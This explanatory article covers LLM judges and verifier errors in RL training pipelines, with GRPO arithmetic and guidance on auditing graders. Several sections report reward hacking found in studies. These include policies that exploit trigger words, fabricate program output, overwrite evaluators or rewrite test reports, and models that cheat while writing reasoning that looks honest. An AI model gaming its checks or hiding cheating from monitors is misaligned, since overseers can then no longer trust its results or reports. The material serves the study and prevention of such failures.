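# LLM judges in training pipelines: filtering data, rating difficulty and finding faulty verifiers

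## What a model judge does in training when it does not give the reward

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of data, a grader or another model's response. It may decide whether to keep an example, whether a problem is easy or hard, or whether a grader is faulty. Judges are best known for replacing human raters in scoring responses that no simple program can score. Many training pipelines also use them when an answer key or a test suite supplies the reward. The judge then checks whether the data and the grader are suitable for training.

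A model judge that does not give the reward inspects other parts of training. It does four jobs: filtering data, rating how difficult a question is, flagging examples with a wrong label or stored answer, and catching a faulty verifier. The verifier is whatever gives the reward in training, whether an answer checker, a test suite or a grading model.

### Where a judge can act

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen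 skills such as mathematics and code, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. They then went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything up to the long-document stage took about 47 days and the rest took about nine.

A judge can work at every stage of training, including pretraining, which has no reward. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a model translate English documents into twelve Indian languages. The same model then compared each translation with its source and scored it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored 75 or more, and the model rewrote the others and checked them once more. NVIDIA warns that a model judging its own translations may favour them.

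Filtering can be much stricter in the later stages. *CM2* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, started with 310,000 synthetic dialogues. Fixed rules removed malformed ones and left 280,000. GPT-5 then checked these for errors of meaning and reasoning and rejected nearly nine in ten, leaving 30,000.

A judge can rate difficulty without reading the whole dataset. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), a language model compared pairs of questions and labelled the harder one. A small classifier trained on those labels then sorted the fine-tuning data by difficulty.

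Before reinforcement learning, the judge can also check the grader. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a model that reads the rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring a response) and removes ambiguous or conflicting criteria. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) uses a judge for the same job on a benchmark rather than a training set. The judge read the record of each agent's attempt at a coding task, the submitted code, the verifier's log and the tests, and attributed every failure to either the model or the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that an earlier audit of the task files alone had not flagged. The full revision repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

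### How a reward becomes a lesson

Most of these jobs matter because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to score responses, while RLVR uses a verification function instead. For a school mathematics problem, the function extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the stored reference answer. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a match and 0 for anything else, while many later set-ups use 1 and 0.

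The model in training is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. A score of 1 means little in isolation, since the task may have been trivial. The algorithm in *Tulu 3* therefore trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the policy attempts each task several times and the group's own average serves as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

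Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce those tokens again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If two of eight rollouts pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update favours the two passing rollouts at the expense of the six failing ones.

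If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, as they are when all eight fail. A group with identical rewards uses computing time but contributes no gradient, so the policy learns nothing from the task.

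The pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that the verifier accepts, thus indicates whether the model can learn anything from a task, but not whether what it learns is correct.

### Errors of the verifier and errors of the judge

A verifier can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks drawn from GitHub. The agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch. Hidden tests then determine the reward. One test relied on a private method and a private flag that the description never named, so a correct patch built another way would fail. In another task, a patch passed every test even though it ignored one of the options that the function accepts.

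A single verifier error like this can have a large effect in GRPO. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, each should get an advantage of zero. But if the verifier mistakenly accepts one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than either success in the example above. If it mistakenly rejects one of eight correct attempts, that attempt gets about −2.65. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) concludes from a survey of 58 studies that whether such errors do lasting harm depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to reproduce them.

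The judge also makes errors, either flagging a sound item (a false alarm) or passing a flawed one (a miss). If it raises a false alarm while auditing an answer key, the pipeline may discard or wrongly change a good question. A miss leaves the wrong answer in the key, and the verifier keeps rejecting correct responses for the rest of training, so one miss can cause thousands of false negatives.

Gupta and Joshi identify four places where an error can enter the training loop:

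- The answer key can be wrong or incomplete. In one sample of Text2SQL data, where the task is to turn a question into a database query, 62% of the items had annotation errors.
- Answer extraction and the checker's settings can lose a correct answer. A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key.
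- The checker, test suite or grading model can itself be faulty. One mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.
- The policy may have access that lets it alter the grader. In one experiment with an evaluator that the policy could overwrite, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of cases and truly solving 1.2% of the tasks.

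The material a judge must read to find a fault depends on where the fault is. A judge can detect a wrong stored answer by reading only the question and that answer. To detect a bad extraction rule, it must compare the raw response with what the verifier extracted from it. It can find tampering in the record of the policy's actions.

### Why laboratories came to worry about graders

Graders were fairly easy to write when the tasks were mostly mathematics problems with short answers, but they became harder to write as laboratories moved on to software engineering and office work. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which agents practise. Interviewees consistently said the most important mark of quality was robustness against reward hacking,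 which means earning high scores by gaming the grader. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Another said that checking a grader against hacking takes many iterations.

One reason to check graders is that a cheap task with a bad grader can waste more money than the task cost. The people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, while the company Mechanize estimated that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. The interviewees also described quality control, more than finding experts, as the hard part of producing tasks in large numbers. A judge that can read thousands of graders is attractive for that reason, provided its verdicts are good.

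The interviewees knew the zero-gradient problem from practice. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one pointed out that a task nobody solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Some of the interviewees sell such tasks, and they didn't give a rate of faulty graders. Zhang and colleagues measured one in a sample from SWE-Gym and found that 74% of the tasks a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

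### How inspecting differs from rewarding

A judge can also be the verifier that determines the reward. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for its training software, gives the example of training models not to refuse harmless requests. When a rollout ends, the program sends the request and the response to the judge in a prompt, then searches the judge's reply for one of two fixed labels. The reward is 1 for "complied", 0 for "refused" and 0.5 if neither label appears. The tutorial recommends a deterministic verifier where exact matching or executable tests will do, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable. Laboratories use judges in both roles. The same NVIDIA report that describes a judge filtering translations also describes one that verifies answers in mathematics and science for the reward.

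When the judge's verdict is the reward, training keeps pushing the policy toward whatever the judge will accept. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened that way. A one-off audit of the answer key doesn't create this pressure, because it is finished before training starts and nothing the policy writes can change the result. The protection weakens if a pipeline keeps running the judge on fresh rollouts and drops the ones it flags, since the policy's wording then affects which rollouts are used for training.

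An auditing judge can also read material that would spoil the task for the policy. Zhang and colleagues showed their judges the hidden tests and the gold patch, the reference fix stored with each task. They withheld each task's pass rate, so the link they found between unsolved tasks and faulty tests could not have come from judges assuming that unsolved tasks were broken. A judge that gives the reward can also read a reference answer, but an auditor can examine the grader itself and spend longer on the work.

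The most useful difference from a judge that gives the reward is that someone can check the verdict before acting on it. When a judge in the SWE-Gym audit flagged a test as unfair, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. If the tests accepted the fix, it provided no evidence that they were unfair. Running the tests could not fully settle the question, because a model still had to decide whether the alternative was a reasonable reading of the description. The check could catch false alarms but not missed errors, because it was not run on tests that no judge had flagged. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined a random sample of 79 tasks that the audit had cleared, and found false negatives in two.

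A judge that does not give the reward still influences what the model learns. *DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which the update is an average over the training data of each example's gradient multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every selected example, and an example that a judge has thrown out in effect has a coefficient of 0. Selecting examples therefore sets the weights in the same sum as rewarding them does.

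A model that selects training data can pass on its preferences even when the options are nearly identical. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, trained some models to prefer owls and had them choose among eight barely different versions of each photograph, with the captions fixed. They then trained fresh models on the chosen images. One of these, Qwen3-VL, named the owl as its answer 39.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% after selection by neutral models. In the three other models, the rise was between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The selecting model and the trained model had the same starting point in every case, so the result may not carry over to an unrelated judge.

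In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions and trained a model with no judge in the loop. The model refused the same kinds of question as models trained with the live judge. They then edited only the verdicts on twelve correct answers, all capitals of former states, among 750 training questions. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31% of questions about other former-state capitals it had known before training. With four rejected it refused 85%, and with all twelve, 97%. These verdicts served as rewards, so the experiment is not a direct test of filtering, but it shows that a judge's bias against a kind of question can reach the trained model through a fixed list of verdicts. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not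 reveal the loss, so it is worth breaking a judge's rejections down by type of question before training on what remains.

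## Which reward errors harm training, and how much

Auditing a verifier takes judge calls, test runs and often an expert's time, and not every error is worth that effort. A policy can learn almost normally from a verifier that is wrong on 40% of questions. But if the policy learns to exploit a verifier's errors, training can collapse even when the verifier is seldom wrong at the start.

### Random errors

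Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability b (the false-negative rate), whatever the response contains. Let r* be the reward a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, which fits in one line:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) r*

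The coefficient J = 1 − a − b is the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a wrong response earns 0.1 on average, a correct one earns 0.8, and J is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 0.1 common to both averages cancels out. The remaining gap between correct and wrong responses is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

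GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which verifier errors change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier gives. If the policy solves a task half the time, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 1/0.5, or 2. The verifier in the example accepts 45% of responses, so σ is 0.497 and the gap is 1.41, about 30% smaller. The same error rates reduce the gap more on hard tasks. On a task the policy solves only 5% of the time, the gap falls from 4.59 to 2.05, a loss of 55%, because 70% of the responses the verifier accepts are wrong.

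The sign of J determines whether training improves the policy. When J is positive, Rad and colleagues predict that the policy eventually stops giving wrong answers and that verifier errors only slow learning. A verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, and by the same rule a verifier with J = 0.7 needs about 1.4 times as many. When J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and the policy drifts without improving. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and the policy unlearns what it knew.

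They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
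| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction. The experiment could not show that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped while they were still behind. On this fixed budget, a verifier with J = 0.7 produced less than three quarters of the improvement that a perfect one did. Noisy runs may never catch up if training includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. The analysis predicts that the policy then settles at an error rate that depends on J, however long it trains.

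Of the two settings with J = 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of convergence late in training, but their formula for that stage predicts the opposite. The advantage gap early in training, J/σ, fits the result better. At the untrained model's accuracy of 12.8%, it is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

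### How much random error training tolerates

Training on mathematics problems can tolerate many reward errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO, GRPO's predecessor, to train Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems. They reversed the rewards on a random share of the problems, giving every wrong rollout 1 and every correct one 0. With 40% of problems reversed, a and b are both 0.4 and J is only 0.2. The model still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

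In a second experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead gave the model a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases such as "we know that". Its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2% before its responses grew so long that they ran out of space. They conclude that Qwen already had most of the ability from pretraining, and that training mainly brought out a habit of reasoning in steps. If so, the 40% result shows that noisy rewards can bring out an existing skill, but it is weaker evidence that they can teach a new one.

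Results from other laboratories support that reading. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gain did not carry over to Llama or OLMo models. One suspected cause is that the benchmark was in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a benchmark on which almost any reward helps is a poor test of how much reward error is safe.

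Tolerance to reward errors also failed when Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. J was 0.4 at that error rate, so the random-error model predicts slower learning, not a collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning.

The harm also depends on whether errors affect a whole group of rollouts or single ones. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested both on coding tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping just 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because, in GRPO, flipping a whole group of failures leaves its rewards identical, while flipping just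 one gives that wrong attempt a large advantage. Lv and colleagues never tested flipping individual outputs because they assumed it would do little besides slow training.

The rest of the training set-up can also affect how many points a run loses. Gupta and Joshi report that *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points under random flips. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and omitted clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. A laboratory can therefore use J to predict which way random errors will push a run, but J is a poor guide to how many points the run will lose.

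### Errors that follow a pattern

Real verifiers seldom err at random. For example, a checker might accept every off-by-one answer to a large sum. Such an error is systematic, meaning it depends on something in the question or the response, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. The error rate can therefore change during training even if the verifier stays the same.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on a task with a perfect verifier. The policy had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. Both models initially answered about 20% of questions correctly. The researchers added one kind of error at a time to the verifier and tracked the true score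 alongside the reward. The table gives each trained model's accuracy in one attempt at each of 500 fresh questions.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
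| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected answers that used the LaTeX bracket, the policy stopped writing the bracket and then learned arithmetic as usual. But when the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after 500 steps.

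In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed a change that most users would notice. Egashira and colleagues also point out that a policy cannot work around a verifier that rejects everything in some subject, because it gets no signal there, however long it trains.

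Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. The answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By around step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. In the random-error model, this means a had risen to almost 1 and J had fallen to almost zero. Almost every group then had identical rewards and so provided no gradient, and the policy stopped improving even though its reward was very high.

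The two trigger words had very different effects. When the policy was rewarded for "Certainly", it opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so its score levelled off at a mediocre value. When it was rewarded for "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output. This method earned full reward but almost never gave the right answer, so the policy's accuracy collapsed.

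### Why a low error rate is no guarantee

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take every response that contains a trigger t, compute the advantage it would have received from the perfect verifier, and average:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of responses containing the trigger and A* is the advantage under correct rewards. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A positive value means the phrase tends to accompany good answers.

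To test the idea, they took three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's responses. They chose 51 and trained one model for each, with a verifier that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of the OLMo runs show the pattern:

- "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over, with a true score of 0.02.
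- "To the result" was nearly as common, at 12.1%, but had a conditional advantage of +0.27. The policy kept doing correct arithmetic and levelled off at 0.68.
- "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of responses, with a conditional advantage of −0.14. The phrase faded away and the policy reached 0.89, about as good as a clean run.
- "Add the first" was the rarest, at 5.1%, with a conditional advantage of +0.21. It spread along with correct answers and the score levelled off at 0.72.

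A trigger that accompanies bad answers is therefore most dangerous when it is already common, because the policy samples it often enough to reinforce it before correct answers become dominant. Each phrase had only one run, and 18 of the 51 runs stopped early, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

The initial error rate does not capture these differences. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing them on only one side of the true value. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the policies ended up worse, particularly OLMo. This is probably because the two-sided range was still centred on the right answer, whereas the one-sided range rewarded the policy for consistently guessing too high or too low.

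Some systematic false positives did little harm because the policy could not exploit them reliably. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, most policies only learned more slowly. When "python" triggered a false positive only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" at all, so it never triggered that error. But when the verifier accepted near misses, the same model did worse than the base models and often collapsed. The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

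Occasional use of a perfect verifier helped limit the damage. When it was used at one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the "python" run still collapsed. Preventing that collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Whether an expensive verifier is worth it

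A large experiment with real verifiers suggests that accuracy requirements can be looser. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical questions from HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench. The verifier was a language model that marked each criterion in a rubric as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted sum of these marks. The researchers screened 52 models as verifiers and trained policies with 12 of them. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as the reference for measuring each verifier's agreement and for scoring the finished policies.

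A verifier's agreement with the reference, measured by F1, did not reliably predict which verifier would train the best policy. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On the hard HealthBench questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.16 before training. It scored 0.34 after training with either Gemma 4 31B, whose F1 was 0.83, or the cheaper Gemma 4 26B, whose F1 was 0.76. Training with Grok 4.20, one of the expensive options, gave 0.32. On the wider set of questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference far more often than Grok did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok.

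At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across all the datasets, Gemma 4 26B cut grading costs by 98.8% compared with the reference models and came within 1 point of the best verifier tested, on a 100-point scale. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy, where one existed, saved 99.7% and fell 2.7 points short on average. On the wider HealthBench set, this rule fell 6.2 points short and achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

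These savings apply only to the cost of grading. They are also measured against reference models that were too expensive to use for training, so the experiment cannot show whether an expensive reference would have trained a better policy. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, but a laboratory with new tasks would have to choose a verifier without such results. They did not run controlled repeats with different random seeds, which makes gaps of a point or two hard to interpret. They also did not test for reward hacking. On PRBench, responses grew to an average of about 4,900 tokens, just under the 5,000-token limit, and the added length may be useful detail or padding that the verifiers rewarded.

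Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.76 as a verifier, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it scored 0.08, half its score before training. The cause is unknown. LFM2 24B, the weakest verifier with an F1 of 0.54, still slightly improved the largest policy, but the smallest policy's responses shrank to about one token.

Agreement is a poor guide partly because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in a group. If a verifier wrongly grants the same criterion to all eight rollouts, this counts as eight disagreements but changes no advantages. The same mistake on only one rollout counts as one disagreement but changes all eight advantages. F1 also counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives some criteria much more weight.

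### What to look for before paying for an audit

Many of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different types of error. Claims that training is robust are based mostly on randomly flipped rewards, which the policy cannot learn to exploit, whereas most collapses come from false positives that the policy can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi add a third type, errors tied to particular questions, which the policy can neither trigger nor avoid. In one run on Python exercises with leaky tests, the training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on separate tests barely changed. Wrong answer keys also belong to this third type, and Zhu and Kang found that accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong keys grows.

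Some results still conflict after this sorting. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than it was before training, and only those with 92% or more improved it. But in the HealthBench experiment, a verifier with 66% accuracy raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.16 to 0.27. Averaging over a dozen or so criteria may cancel some of the verifier's errors, but nobody has tested that explanation. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and none trains on the long agent tasks whose graders are hardest to write.

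Researchers also disagree about which metric to improve. Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J, while Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye recommend maximising precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. The J/σ formula suggests that the better choice depends on task difficulty. For example, a stricter verifier might cut the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.02 but raise the false negative rate from 0.2 to 0.5, lowering J from 0.7 to 0.48. The advantage gap would then shrink from 1.41 to 1.09 on a task the policy solves half the time, but grow from 2.05 to 2.34 on a task it solves 5% of the time, making the stricter verifier better for training on the harder task. The calculation assumes random errors and large groups.

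A small sample from the untrained policy can show where an audit is most likely to help. Egashira and colleagues used 16 rollouts on each of 576 questions. With trusted labels for a sample of both accepted and rejected responses, a laboratory can estimate a, b and J. It should estimate them separately for each type of question, because a good average can hide a subject in which the verifier rejects everything. It should then read the accepted wrong responses to find features they share, such as a phrase, a format or a habit of rounding. For each feature, it can count how often the policy produces it and compute the conditional advantage. Common features with a negative conditional advantage are the most urgent to fix, while scattered false negatives can usually wait.

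The main weakness of this check is that it cannot find behaviours the policy has not yet produced. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses has about a 40% chance of being absent from a sample of 9,216. A training run like the arithmetic one generates 128,000 rollouts, so the same behaviour would appear about 13 times even if it never became more common. If a policy could tamper with a verifier, reading the verifier's code is a better way to find its gaps than sampling responses.

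### When cheating spreads beyond the task

Besides hurting performance on the task itself, rewarding a policy for cheating may change how it behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that models which learned to exploit coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and open training software in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

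They trained two OLMo and two GPT-OSS models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems whose test system had three known holes. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, define an object that counted as equal to everything, or rewrite the test report to say "passed". For some models, the instructions described these tricks and said not to use them. Others were trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the tricks before reinforcement learning began.

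Most of the models learned to cheat, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over six evaluations. The worst models that had read about the tricks in their instructions averaged between 4.0% and 6.4%. Models that had learned about the tricks from documents and then cheated averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%. The Frame Colleague evaluation accounted for most of the increase. The worst of these models failed it 65% of the time and failed the other five evaluations far less often. The GPT-OSS models that had only read the documents never learned to cheat.

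Cheating was not the only possible cause of the misalignment. When the researchers repeated the training with the three holes closed, the smaller OLMo model still drifted slightly towards misalignment. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own models. The reproduction therefore supports a link between rewarded cheating and wider misbehaviour in some models, but it does not establish that the effect is reliable or how large it is.

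In both experiments, researchers planted the holes and made sure the models knew about them, so neither measures the risk from an ordinary faulty test suite. Both also concern deliberate tampering, and there is no comparable evidence for a verifier that accepts a rounded number. This difference in evidence is a reason to prioritize holes that let a policy alter or bypass its tests over other false positives, even when the policy has not yet used them.

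Such cheating can be hard to detect from the policy's reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that with a stronger KL penalty, the larger OLMo model still cheated but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt. A judge that reads only the reasoning could pass those rollouts, so it also needs the submitted code and the test log.

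## Testing the judge before relying on it

A judge that audits answer keys or test suites also makes mistakes, so someone has to measure them before acting on its verdicts. This involves writing the criterion, drawing a stratified sample, having people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts, counting the judge's false alarms and misses, revising the prompt, and testing again on fresh items.

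### Writing the criterion and labelling a sample

Two people applying the criterion separately should reach the same answer. They may disagree on "Is this a good test?", so it is better to ask "Does this test reject a patch that follows the task description?", because a labeller can defend the answer with an example.

If the criterion is vague, the labellers will disagree with each other. The judge in *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) decided whether a model had held its position or given in to pressure. Two people labelled the same 30 items, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.395, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with them was about the same, between 0.405 and 0.469. In such a case, rewriting the judge's prompt can do little until someone rewrites the criterion. In *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants*, Manoharan, Zhao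 and colleagues (2026) require a kappa of at least 0.6 between human labellers before they trust a judge to grade the difficulty of coding sessions.

The sample should be random within strata, which are groups chosen in advance, such as data sources, types of item and the judge's verdicts. Stratifying by verdict helps because flaws are usually rare. If 5% of items are flawed, a simple random sample needs 600 items to include about 30 flawed ones. Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items finds flaws sooner, but each group's results must then be weighted by its share of the dataset.

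Manoharan and colleagues ask for at least 300 items. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison. Thirty is a small sample for testing the judge itself. If 10 of 30 flagged items are flawed, the true share of flawed items could plausibly be between 19% and 51%.

Labellers should not see the judge's verdicts, because people tend to adopt them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowd workers assign themes to 200 quotes from community conversations. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions did not save the workers time. These themes were subjective, and experts checking a mathematical answer may be harder to sway, but hiding the verdict takes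 no extra work.

When reviewers have to see the judge's verdicts, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests including some deliberately wrong ones to check that the reviewers are still reading critically. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that labellers tend to refine their standards as they work. It is therefore worth relabelling the earliest items at the end.

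### Counting false alarms and misses

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are flawed, and false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, and misses lower it.

*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code, compared its LLM judge with human labellers. Three people labelled every item without seeing the judge's verdicts or reasons, and their majority label served as the reference. In one batch of 100 items, the judge (Claude Opus 5) and the human majority both labelled 21 positive. The judge alone labelled 3 positive, the human majority alone labelled 2 positive, and neither labelled the other 74 positive. The judge's precision was therefore 21/24, or 87.5%, and its recall was 21/23, or 91.3%.

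Cohen's kappa compares the agreement observed, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The judge and the people agreed on 95 of the 100 items, so pₒ is 0.95. The judge gave a positive label 24% of the time and the people 23%. Two raters labelling at random at those rates would agree on about 64% of the items (0.24 × 0.23 + 0.76 × 0.77). Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.86.

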